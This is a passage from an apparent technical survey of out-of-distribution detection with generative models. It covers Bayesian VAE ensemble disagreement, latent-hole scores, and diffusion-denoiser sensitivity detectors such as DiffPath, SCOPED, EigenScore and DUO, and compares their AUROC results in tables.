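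A model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a one-parameter model in which detection keeps improving, without limit, as the parameter moves away from the value that matches the training distribution exactly. In another experiment, deliberately degrading a Gaussian model of the training data improved detection at every step. These examples do not show that better models always detect worse, and Serrà and colleagues mostly saw their complexity score improve with larger versions of Glow.

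Fang and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on learning from familiar data alone that no choice of score removes. When familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap, the best decision in the overlap depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are there. Two unfamiliar sources can require different decisions while the training data stay the same, so a single detector must do worse than the best possible detector on at least one of them. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not rule out methods that assume something about the unfamiliar data, such as that they have lower intrinsic dimension or share a background with the training set. It also does not explain the failure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both.

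## Disagreement between plausible generative models, and latent holes

A likelihood comes from one setting of a model's weights, and training could have ended at many others that fit the data about as well. Models with these other weights have to agree roughly on images like the training data, but they can disagree on other inputs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that if we distrust a single classifier on unfamiliar inputs, we should distrust a single density model too, since both are neural networks trained to one best-fitting setting of their weights.

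To estimate a generative model's epistemic uncertainty about an input x, one samples M settings of the weights, θ₁ to θ_M, computes log p(x|θ) under each, and measures how much the results differ. Averaging the results instead does not help, because if every sampled model gives images of house numbers a high density, so does the average. The method also relies on the models being imperfect, since perfect density models would all assign the same low density to an unfamiliar input.

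### Three formulas for disagreement

The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) comes from statistics, where it estimates how much worse a model will fit new data than its training data. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, turned it into a score for single inputs:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

"WAIC, but Why?" trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and scored each input by WAIC, the mean of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance. A low score marks an unfamiliar input. A single model tended to give house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as such models usually do, and its AUROC was only 0.075. WAIC raised this to 1.00. On celebrity faces, which defeat most corrections to the likelihood, it raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.997. WAIC failed to detect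 CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down (AUROC 0.504).

Choi and colleagues had not expected WAIC to work. In a toy version with Gaussians, WAIC is highest at the centre of the distribution, where samples almost never fall, so it should have the same weakness as the likelihood. They tentatively suggest that it worked because distances from the centre of Glow's latent space varied more from model to model for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 images. This shows where the models differ, but does not explain why five similar models should differ so much on house numbers.

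WAIC's success did not extend to VAEs. Using five VAEs trained on clothing images, Choi and colleagues got a score of 0.766 for detecting digits. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato got 0.541 on the same pair of datasets, and 0.293 with house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. For detecting credit-card fraud, WAIC scored 0.947 and a single VAE scored 0.946.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drop the mean and keep only the disagreement. Suppose one added x to the training data. By Bayes' rule, each sampled model's share of the posterior would then be proportional to the likelihood it gives x:

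$$w_m = \frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_j p(x|\theta_j)}, \qquad D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}$$

Statisticians call D the effective sample size. It ranges from 1 to M, and a low value indicates an unfamiliar input. If four sampled models give x equal likelihoods, each share is 0.25, the squares sum to 0.25 and D = 4. In this case, the input provides no evidence about which model is right. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the squares sum to 0.9412 and D is about 1.06, because one model has nearly all the weight.

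D saturates quickly. A ratio of 97 to 1 between two likelihoods is a difference of only 4.6 nats, which for a small colour image is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Once the models differ by more than that, D is close to 1 and cannot rank inputs any further. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), whose work became a chapter of Glazunov's dissertation, proposed a score without this ceiling, the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods:

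$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\log p(x|\theta_m) - \overline{\log p(x|\theta)}\right)^2}$$

For the four models above, s is 2.3 nats. If the favoured model's lead were ten times as large, s would be 23 nats, but D would fall only from 1.06 to 1.00. They also tried the entropy of the shares w, which did slightly better than D throughout.

### Sampling the weights of a VAE

A Bayesian VAE has a distribution over its decoder's weights. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sampled from this distribution with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), a version of HMC that works on small batches of data, and saved one set of weights after each pass through the training images. In one variant, all the decoders share an encoder. A second variant samples a separate encoder for each decoder, because a single encoder can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images.

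A VAE's likelihood is an integral over latent points, so each sampled model needs an estimate of it. The usual method is importance sampling: draw K latent points from the encoder's cloud and average

$$p(x|\theta) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x|z_k,\theta)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k|x)}, \qquad z_k \sim q(z|x)$$

The estimate therefore varies from run to run, even with the weights fixed.

With sampled encoders, D reached an AUROC of 0.921 for clothing against digits and 0.814 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.557 and 0.574 for the likelihood. In a harder test that held out two of the ten kinds of clothing as the unfamiliar data, D reached 0.683, or 0.693 with a shared encoder. Their VAE's likelihood did poorly on house numbers against CIFAR-10 and decently in the other direction, the reverse of what Nalisnick and colleagues had found with Glow, so they did not test D on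 the well-known failure case, CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

Glazunov did, and also compared three ways of sampling the decoder. The first was SGHMC. The second, Bayes by Backprop, learns a mean and a spread for every weight by gradient descent. The third, SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian), fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. Glazunov sampled 200 decoders with each method. The table gives AUROCs, again with the training dataset before the arrow.

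| Weights from | Score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | FashionMNIST → MNIST | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | MNIST → FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | WAIC | 0.612 | 0.595 | 0.645 | 1.000 |
| Bayes by Backprop | Effective sample size | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.852 | 0.990 |
| Bayes by Backprop | Standard deviation | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| SGHMC | WAIC | 0.624 | 0.558 | 0.622 | 0.999 |
| SGHMC | Effective sample size | 0.804 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.973 |
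| SGHMC | Standard deviation | 0.925 | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| SWAG | WAIC | 0.643 | 0.199 | 0.628 | 0.804 |
| SWAG | Effective sample size | 0.733 | 0.800 | 0.776 | 0.949 |
| SWAG | Standard deviation | 0.713 | 0.199 | 0.593 | 0.804 |

With SGHMC or Bayes by Backprop, the standard deviation works on both dataset pairs, whichever dataset is treated as out-of-distribution. Few of the likelihood corrections do this. However, these VAEs had an easier task than Glow because their averaged likelihood was not strongly inverted to begin with. It already had an AUROC of about 0.60 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

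Glazunov attributes WAIC's poor results to its mean term. Likelihoods differ far more between images than between sampled models, so variation in the mean hides the disagreement between models. The rows for Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC fit this explanation, but the SWAG rows seem to show the opposite. On the two grey-image pairs, WAIC and the standard deviation have identical AUROCs, as expected if the variance outweighed the mean. The variance grows with the square of the differences between models, so the balance between WAIC's two terms depends on how widely a method spreads its samples. This may partly explain why WAIC's results are so inconsistent.

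SWAG was the fastest of the three methods to train, at 371 minutes, compared with 1,473 for SGHMC and 1,628 for Bayes by Backprop. An ordinary VAE took 345. But SWAG's standard deviation is badly inverted for clothing against digits, so the faster training isn't worth it. All three methods are also slow at test time, because they estimate each image's likelihood under each of the 200 decoders.

### One ordinary VAE does as well

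When an image is scored with many sampled VAEs, both the weights and the latent points drawn by importance sampling vary. Glazunov separated the two by training one ordinary VAE, with fixed weights, and repeatedly estimating the same image's likelihood. The standard deviation of these estimates detected unfamiliar images just as well. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.909 for a Bayesian VAE in the same round of experiments. For digits against clothing, both methods reached 0.998.

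So the Bayesian method, which took four or five times as long to train, was unnecessary for this purpose, and the good AUROCs are weak evidence that uncertainty about the weights detects unfamiliar images. Most of the variation came from the decoder's term, log p(x|z), which changes sharply between neighbouring latent points when the image is unfamiliar. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's scores use the same kind of estimate and may work partly because of the same sampling noise. A flow's likelihood is exact, so the variation in Choi and colleagues' Glow results came from real disagreement among the five models.

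The same confusion arises in diffusion models. BayesDiff (2024) fits a Gaussian around the trained weights of the denoiser's last layer (a Laplace approximation) and carries the resulting variance through the denoising steps to estimate the uncertainty of each pixel. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that this estimate mixes uncertainty about the weights with the randomness of the diffusion process, which remains however well the model is trained. Its method tracks only the uncertainty about the weights. *EMoE* (2025) controls for the randomness by comparing expert sub-networks inside a text-to-image model on the same prompt and starting noise, so any difference comes from the experts. A Bayesian VAE could use the same control by scoring an image under every sampled decoder with the same latent points.

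This work is moving away from full ensembles because they require training several large generators, which *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) calls prohibitively expensive. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a Laplace approximation to an already trained diffusion model. HyperDiff, one of the methods that *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) considers, trains a second network to produce plausible weights for the denoiser. These methods mostly estimate how far to trust a generated image, which is a different task from flagging a supplied image. They make it practical to sample the weights of a large model, but they do not show whether WAIC or the standard deviation would detect unfamiliar inputs to such a model. Glazunov's experiments used VAEs with at most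 70 latent coordinates, on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller.

These methods assume that plausible models differ more when they have less data, and a small test supports this. Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, trained 30 diffusion models from different random starts on points in eight clusters around a ring. They measured how realistic each model's samples were and how much of the data those samples covered. The models differed more on these measures as the number of training points fell from 10,000 to 2,500. Architecture also mattered, with the shallowest and deepest networks differing more than those in between, so disagreement does not reflect missing data alone.

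### Holes in the latent space

Glazunov proposes that unfamiliar images land in latent holes, regions of latent space to which the encoder sends no training images. The decoder has not been trained on points in these regions, which would explain how a single VAE could detect such images by the unsteadiness of its decoder. The prior may still give a hole high density, so points there can look typical under the prior.

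The argument starts from compactness. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge, and a continuous function sends a compact set to another compact set. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a compact set and an encoder is continuous, so the centres of its clouds all lie in a bounded region, whatever the images. Glazunov sees a theoretical flaw here, because the VAE's Gaussian prior extends to infinity. That seems overstated, because the prior puts hardly any probability far out and the encoder's Gaussian clouds extend to infinity too. The practical objection is stronger, because nobody controls how large the bounded region is. An ordinary VAE trained on digits put some unfamiliar images as far as seven standard deviations from the centre and others among the digits. If the region were small enough for the training images to fill most of it,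 the only free space left for unfamiliar images would be the gaps.

One way to bound the region is to put the latent space on the surface of a sphere. Glazunov trained such a VAE on only the digits zero and one, which formed two clusters on an ordinary sphere. Nines landed densely in a gap between the clusters. But spheres are impractical for realistic models because the surface area of a unit sphere shrinks towards zero above about twenty dimensions.

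The other way is to limit how fast the encoder can change. An encoder f has Lipschitz constant M if

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le M\,\|x - y\|$$

for all images x and y. Measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. Two images are then at most 1 apart, so their encodings are at most M apart. Glazunov sets M to √m + 2, rounded, for a latent space of m coordinates, since samples from the prior lie about √m from the centre. To enforce it, each of the K layers gets a constant of M^(1/K), and these multiply to M.

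M is 5 for 10 coordinates and 10 for 70. The constraint for 70 coordinates is loose because it leaves each one a range of 10, while 70 draws from a standard Gaussian would seldom go beyond 4 in either direction.

To compute the hole score, one encodes the image, draws N latent points from its cloud, and takes the standard deviation of the decoder's log-likelihoods:

$$h(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p(x|z_i) - \overline{\log p(x|z)}\right)^2}, \qquad z_i \sim q(z|x)$$

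h is low where the decoder has had plenty of training, because neighbouring latent points decode to similar images there, and high in a hole, where they decode to different images. Computing the score requires one model, one encoder pass and N decoder passes. The table compares its AUROCs with those of three older scores on an ordinary VAE.

| Score | MNIST → FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST → MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN |
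|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.611 |
| Complexity | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.959 |
| Typicality | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.598 |
| Hole score, constrained encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.918 |

The hole score does well on all three pairs. The complexity score beats it on house numbers but gets digits against clothing exactly backwards. In the experiment with zeros and ones on a sphere, however, plain likelihood did better than the hole score, detecting the other eight digits with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.891 for the hole score on the same model.

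It is less clear whether the constraint on the encoder matters. The unconstrained VAE with repeated likelihood estimates reached 0.931 on house numbers, slightly more than the constrained VAE's 0.918, though the architectures differed. To isolate the effect of compactness, Glazunov multiplied the images' pixel values by increasing factors. Both VAEs detected the brightened images almost perfectly up to a factor of seven. The unconstrained VAE then fell to 0.534 at nine and zero at eleven, while the constrained one stayed above 0.95. But a pixel value of nine is impossible in an image whose values run from 0 to 1, so a simple range check would catch it.

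An image could also have a high hole score h without being in a hole, because h partly measures reconstruction error. Suppose the decoder reconstructs x as x̂, and a small move in latent space changes the reconstruction by Δ. For a decoder with a squared-error likelihood, the log-likelihood changes by about (x − x̂)·Δ. (Glazunov's decoders predict pixel probabilities, for which the same formula holds if Δ is the change in log-odds.) This change is large when neighbouring latent points decode to different images, but also when the reconstruction is poor.

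Glazunov tested the hole explanation by making the decoder smoother, which should shrink every hole. As predicted, detection got worse as the smoothing increased. But a very smooth decoder also reconstructs familiar images badly, which alone could make them harder to tell from unfamiliar ones. The most direct evidence is the picture of the nines on the sphere, but it comes from a tiny model. For larger latent spaces, the main evidence that unfamiliar images land in holes is their high hole score.

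### Adversarial inputs and the sorting algorithm

The same qualification applies to adversarial inputs, which Glazunov also places in the holes on the strength of their scores. Two sorts of attack went into the experiments. In one, the attacker alters an image so that a separate classifier gets it wrong. Besides the fast gradient sign method, Glazunov used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which alters the few most influential pixels. In the other, the attacker targets the VAE's own encoder and looks for a small change ε that moves the encoding as far as possible:

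$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\delta}\ \mathrm{SKL}\left[q(z|x+\epsilon),\, q(z|x)\right]$$

SKL is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The table gives the hole score's AUROC for telling altered images from ordinary ones. There was no encoder attack on house numbers.

| Attack | Target | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Classifier | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.867 |
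| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier | 0.922 | 0.950 | 0.774 |
| Saliency map | Classifier | 0.930 | 0.840 | 0.828 |
| Encoder attack | VAE | 0.979 | 0.934 | – |

The VAE was trained without the classifier or its labels, but surprisingly it can detect some adversarial inputs made to fool that classifier. Detection gets worse as the photographs get more complicated. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on house numbers, a threshold that catches 80% of the altered images also flags 56% of the ordinary ones.

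A high hole score does not distinguish an attack from an unfamiliar image, so Glazunov added a second stage. An encoder attack barely changes the image, which means that a good latent point for it still exists and the attack has only pushed the encoding away from it. An unfamiliar image has no good latent point to return to. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode the image and compute its hole score. If the score is below the threshold, call the image ordinary and stop.
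2. Otherwise, run HMC on the latent point (not on the weights, as in a Bayesian network), which tends to move it to where the prior and the decoder both give a high density.
3. Decode the latent point from before and after this step, and measure how similar each result is to the input, on a scale where 1 means identical.
4. If the similarity has changed by more than a second threshold, call the image an attack. Otherwise, call it an outlier.

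On digits, encoder attacks changed the similarity much more than unfamiliar images did. The weakest attack raised it from 0.43 to 0.85, and two stronger ones raised it by 0.37 and 0.39, while unfamiliar images (clothing, Japanese characters and plain white) changed it by 0.05 to 0.07. The gap was smaller for a VAE trained on clothing, where encoder attacks raised the similarity by about 0.19 and unfamiliar images changed it by at most 0.05.

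For attacks on the classifier, similarity changed by 0.01 to 0.09 on digits and 0.05 to 0.11 on clothing, which overlaps with the changes for outliers. Glazunov writes in the dissertation's summary that the algorithm accurately separates ordinary inputs, outliers and two types of adversarial input, but acknowledges in the chapter that the similarity gain cannot distinguish outliers from attacks on the classifier. In effect, the algorithm sorts inputs into ordinary ones, encoder attacks and everything else. Glazunov gives similarity values for each group but no error rate for the whole procedure. Glazunov also notes that HMC may be too slow for real-time use, and that an encoder attack strong enough to push the latent point very far away still defeats the procedure.

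None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. The attacks on the classifier did not target the VAE, and the encoder attack did not include the hole score in its objective. The encoder attack may even have made detection easier, because it drove the encoding as far away as possible, whereas an attacker trying to get past a VAE filter in front of a classifier would want the altered image to look ordinary to the VAE. WAIC has passed only a similar test. Choi and colleagues altered inputs to raise their likelihood under a VAE. Likelihood then had an AUROC of practically zero and WAIC had one of 1.00, but the attack did not target the variance, which WAIC also uses.

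An adaptive attack would not be difficult to set up, because the encoder and decoder are both differentiable and an attacker can follow the gradients of both the hole score and the classifier's loss. The AUROCs in the table therefore apply only to attackers who are unaware of the filter, and do not bound how often an informed attacker would get past it.

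## Scores read from a diffusion model's denoiser

The hole score measures how sharply a VAE's decoder changes between neighbouring latent points. A diffusion model allows similar measurements on the image itself. One can add noise to an image, run the denoiser, and measure how accurately it removes the noise or how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. These scores don't use the model's likelihood, which ranks unfamiliar images about as badly as a flow's likelihood does.

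### Reconstruction error

The most direct of these scores is reconstruction error. To compute it for an image x:

1. Add Gaussian noise ε of strength σ, which gives x̃ = x + σε. (This is the training mixture, rescaled so that the image keeps its full strength.)
2. Run the denoiser on x̃. Subtracting the predicted noise leaves an estimate D(x̃) of the clean image.
3. Take the squared distance between D(x̃) and x.
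4. Repeat at several noise levels and average.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports that a denoiser's reconstruction error is often larger on images like its training data than on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a detector based on this error assumes. The error had an AUROC of 0.148 for detecting house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, but 0.993 for detecting CIFAR-10 images when the model was trained on house numbers. Likelihood shows the same asymmetry.

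The score can be inverted even when the denoiser is perfect, with unfamiliar inputs getting lower errors than familiar ones. Suppose that familiar inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. The best denoiser halves the noisy value, since half of its variance is noise. For an input x and noise ε, the error is then (ε − x)/2, and its expected square is x²/4 + 1/4. This averages 0.5 for familiar inputs, but only 0.31 for unfamiliar inputs with mean 0 and variance 0.25.

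Javid and colleagues split the difference between the two average errors into two terms. Let p be the familiar source and q the unfamiliar one. The ideal denoisers for them, D_p and D_q, return the average of all the clean images from their own source that could lie under x̃. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_p(\tilde x)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p(\tilde x)\|^2 = (V_q - V_p) + \mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(\tilde x) - D_p(\tilde x)\|^2$$

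where V_p is the average squared error of D_p on familiar images and V_q is that of D_q on unfamiliar ones. The bracket compares how easy the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, and it can have either sign. The last term is the cost of using the wrong denoiser, which is never negative. There is no cross term because the errors of D_q average to zero at every x̃. In the example, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the mismatch is 0.11, so the total is −0.19.

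To measure the terms on real images, the researchers trained a second denoiser on house numbers. House numbers were easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem split the average log-likelihood in the same way, with entropy in place of ease of denoising. Replacing likelihood with reconstruction error therefore does not solve the problem of simple images.

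### What a denoiser's sensitivity measures

Two identities connect an ideal denoiser to the density p_σ of noisy familiar images. Tweedie's formula is

$$D(\tilde x) = \tilde x + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x)$$

The best estimate of the clean image is the noisy image, moved in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, by σ² times the slope. Papers on diffusion call this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with a detection score, so it is simply "the gradient" here. Miyasawa's identity concerns the next derivative:

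$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\,|\,\tilde x) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D(\tilde x)}{\partial \tilde x} = \sigma^2\left(I + \sigma^2\,\nabla^2 \log p_\sigma(\tilde x)\right)$$

The left side is the posterior covariance, the spread of the clean images that could have produced x̃. The derivative of D is the denoiser's sensitivity, a matrix showing how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. If a slight change in the noisy image changes the estimate a lot, quite different clean images are still possible. In the example above, the denoiser halves its input, so its sensitivity is 0.5 and the variance is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as V_p.

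In that case, the sensitivity is the same for every input, so it is useless for detection. It becomes informative when the familiar data form separate groups. Suppose that familiar inputs are −1 or 1, equally often, that unfamiliar inputs are all 0, and that the noise has variance 1. A noisy value near 0 fits −1 and 1 about equally well, so the denoiser returns something close to their average, 0, which is also the unfamiliar value. Reconstruction error is therefore again lower for unfamiliar inputs (0.39) than for familiar ones (0.45). But the denoiser's estimate rises steeply from −1 to 1 around 0, so the posterior variance is higher for unfamiliar inputs, averaging 0.61, compared with 0.45 for familiar ones.

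Javid and colleagues prove a general version in which familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. The total posterior variance is higher on average for unfamiliar data at every noise level, while reconstruction error ranks the two correctly only if the noise is small compared with the distance between the sheets. In very heavy noise, the difference in variance shrinks toward zero because the uncertainty is nearly the same for every input, so detectors measure sensitivity at low to moderate noise. The theorem covers only this layout, though, and real unfamiliar images need not lie between clusters of familiar ones.

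Posterior covariance is different from epistemic uncertainty. In the last example, the variance at 0 is 1 even though the denoiser is exactly right about the familiar data and there is nothing left to learn about its weights. This uncertainty comes from the noise that the detector added. Estimating epistemic uncertainty would still require several plausible denoisers.

The identity also assumes that the clean image came from the familiar source. If it didn't, the covariance describes the spread of familiar images that would fit the noisy version, and these may look nothing like the actual clean image. A trained network satisfies the identity only as far as it approximates the ideal denoiser, and training does not ensure that it does so for inputs unlike the familiar data.

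### The path from image to noise

A diffusion model also defines a deterministic path from any image to noise. DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh introduced in 2024, follows this path in about ten steps and records the gradient and how fast it changes. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, use a version with five steps:

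$$s(x) = \Big\|\sum_t \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\Big\|^p + \Big\|\sum_t \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\Big\|^p$$

Here ε_θ is the noise that the model predicts at step t, which equals the gradient up to a known factor, and p is 3. The second term measures how much the path bends. The method then fits a smooth curve (a kernel density estimate) to the scores of familiar images and flags inputs whose score is rare, whether too high or too low.

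One diffusion model can serve many familiar datasets, since only the curve has to change. The justification is a formula that expresses the KL divergence between two sources as a sum, along the path, of differences between their gradients. But the formula uses gradients from two models, one for each source, so it does not guarantee that a single model trained on other images will separate the two sources.

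On six medical benchmarks, a single pretrained model averaged an AUROC of 0.833 for classes held out of the familiar dataset and 0.937 for images from other datasets. Retraining for each benchmark lowered the first figure to 0.778 but raised the second to 0.983. The pretrained model did worst on held-out classes of kidney tissue (0.646), where an energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers reached 0.834. The pretrained model took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a method that reconstructs the image.

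The results depend heavily on the training images. On held-out types of blood cell, a model trained on ImageNet reached 0.597, one trained on blood cells reached 0.886, and one trained on about 90,000 tissue slides reached 0.896. Training on all the colour medical datasets together lowered the result to 0.775, so a broader training set is not always better.

### Gradient and curvature at a single point

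Following a path means running the model many times in sequence. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, measure the gradient and the curvature of the log-density at one noise level instead and take their ratio:

$$T(\tilde x) = \frac{\|\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p_\sigma(\tilde x)}$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over the familiar data, so T should be near 1 for a typical input. For a standard Gaussian, T is the squared distance from the centre divided by the number of dimensions, so SCOPED is a kind of typicality test that uses only local measurements.

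Computing the full matrix of second derivatives would take far too long, but its trace is enough. Multiplying the matrix by a random vector v, then taking the dot product of the result with v, gives the trace on average and takes about as much compute as one run of the model. SCOPED does this at two noise levels, fits a smooth curve to the values of T for familiar inputs at each level, and keeps the more anomalous of the two results. In total, it needs two model runs and two matrix-vector products, which is about as much compute as four model runs.

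With one diffusion model trained on CelebA's faces, SCOPED averaged 0.892 over nine pairs of datasets. DiffPath averaged 0.918 with the same model and ten evaluations, and MSMA, an older method, averaged 0.928, also with ten evaluations. SCOPED's lowest score was 0.477, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data.

Barkley and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of noise level, which holds better for the averages than for individual pairs of datasets. With a single noise level, moving from step 300 of the noise schedule to step 200 lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces from 0.867 to 0.280 and raised it for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.460 to 0.756.

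They also multiply T by the sign of the summed gradient, which does not follow from the argument about typical inputs. Leaving out the sign lowers the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602, but raises it for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.468 to 0.863. These large, opposite effects suggest that the theory explains only part of what the detector responds to.

SCOPED can be very sensitive. On recordings of simulated robots, it perfectly separated two controllers that were trained for the same task and differed only in their random seed, though a user might well consider both familiar.

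### Covariance spectra and feature sensitivity

EigenScore, by Shoushtari and colleagues (2026), uses Miyasawa's identity directly. It estimates the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, which are the variances in the directions where the clean image is most uncertain. It finds them by repeatedly applying the denoiser's sensitivity matrix (its Jacobian) to trial directions until the directions stop changing, which takes about 7,000 model evaluations per image.

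DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, measures sensitivity inside the network, because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. On the pairs they examined with house numbers as the unfamiliar data, sensitivity at the output barely differed from its familiar level or moved in the wrong direction, while intermediate layers showed a clear increase. DUO works as follows:

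1. Add noise to the image and choose 32 random directions.
2. Move the noisy image a small step forwards and backwards along each direction, and record how the activations of one intermediate layer change.
3. Put the 32 responses in a matrix and add up its three largest squared singular values. This measures the strongest responses and ignores the rest.
4. Repeat at three noise levels, and combine the result with reconstruction error at five.

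Step 2 takes 192 evaluations, 64 at each of three noise levels, and the reconstructions bring the total to 197. The evaluations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

The layer, the noise levels and the weight of each part all have to be chosen using only familiar images. Javid and colleagues rotate and flip familiar images, then choose the layer whose sensitivity best distinguishes the altered images from the originals. They keep the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among familiar images. This works reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.897, but using one unfamiliar dataset to help choose the layer and noise levels raised the average to 0.920.

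Sensitivity contributes most of the detection performance, averaging 0.856 alone, compared with 0.704 for reconstruction error alone. Reconstruction error helps mainly where it is not inverted, as with models trained on house numbers.

### How the detectors compare

Javid and colleagues ran the detectors on all twelve ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table gives the average AUROC and the results for four of the pairs; the familiar dataset is before the arrow. DDPM-OOD is a more elaborate reconstruction method by Graham and colleagues (2023). Times are for one image on an A100 graphics processor, and SCOPED's number of evaluations comes from its own paper.

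| Detector | Evaluations | Seconds | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 → CelebA | SVHN → CelebA | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.996 | 0.817 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| SCOPED | about 4 | – | 0.658 | 0.553 | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.756 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
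| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

DUO's reported gain of about 6 points is the difference between 0.897 and EigenScore's 0.838, averaged over these twelve pairs of small images. The speed-up of more than thirty times is also relative to EigenScore, which takes 9.48 seconds per image. DUO is no faster than DiffPath in any meaningful way. (Shoushtari is an author of both DUO and EigenScore, so the main rival at least had someone who knew it well to run it.)

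Four of the twelve pairs account for over 80% of the gain, and in three of those four the unfamiliar images are house numbers. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, EigenScore and DUO differ by 0.004, which is too little to separate them when each test used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images. Both do far better than the other detectors on this pair, which is impressive given how similar the photographs are.

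Every detector does badly on at least one pair. DUO is close to guessing on CIFAR-100 against faces (AUROC 0.544), where reconstruction error alone does better (0.697), and it reaches only 0.657 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. EigenScore is inverted on CIFAR-100 against faces, and DiffPath is inverted on house numbers against faces, although the DiffPath paper reports 0.979 for that pair. Both DiffPath results come from models trained on CelebA, but the models have different designs. DDPM-OOD's results also disagree, with 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers here and 0.390 in the comparison that Barkley and colleagues reproduce. I would trust a detector's ranking within one of these tables much more than its absolute AUROC.

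DUO also did well on larger images. With a model trained on 256-by-256-pixel photographs of human faces, it detected animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for the best competing method. With a model trained on ImageNet, DUO's AUROC was 0.952 for house numbers and 0.813 for textures.

### Scores on frozen representations

All these detectors work on pixels. One can also apply the same mathematics to the internal vectors of a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil train a small diffusion model on such vectors, which takes about two minutes, and compute SCOPED's ratio there. They call the result ReSCOPED. For comparison they use the Mahalanobis distance, a much simpler score that involves no diffusion model:

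$$S(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here z is the vector for the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the familiar vectors. The score is the squared distance from z to μ, measured in units of the familiar vectors' spread in each direction.

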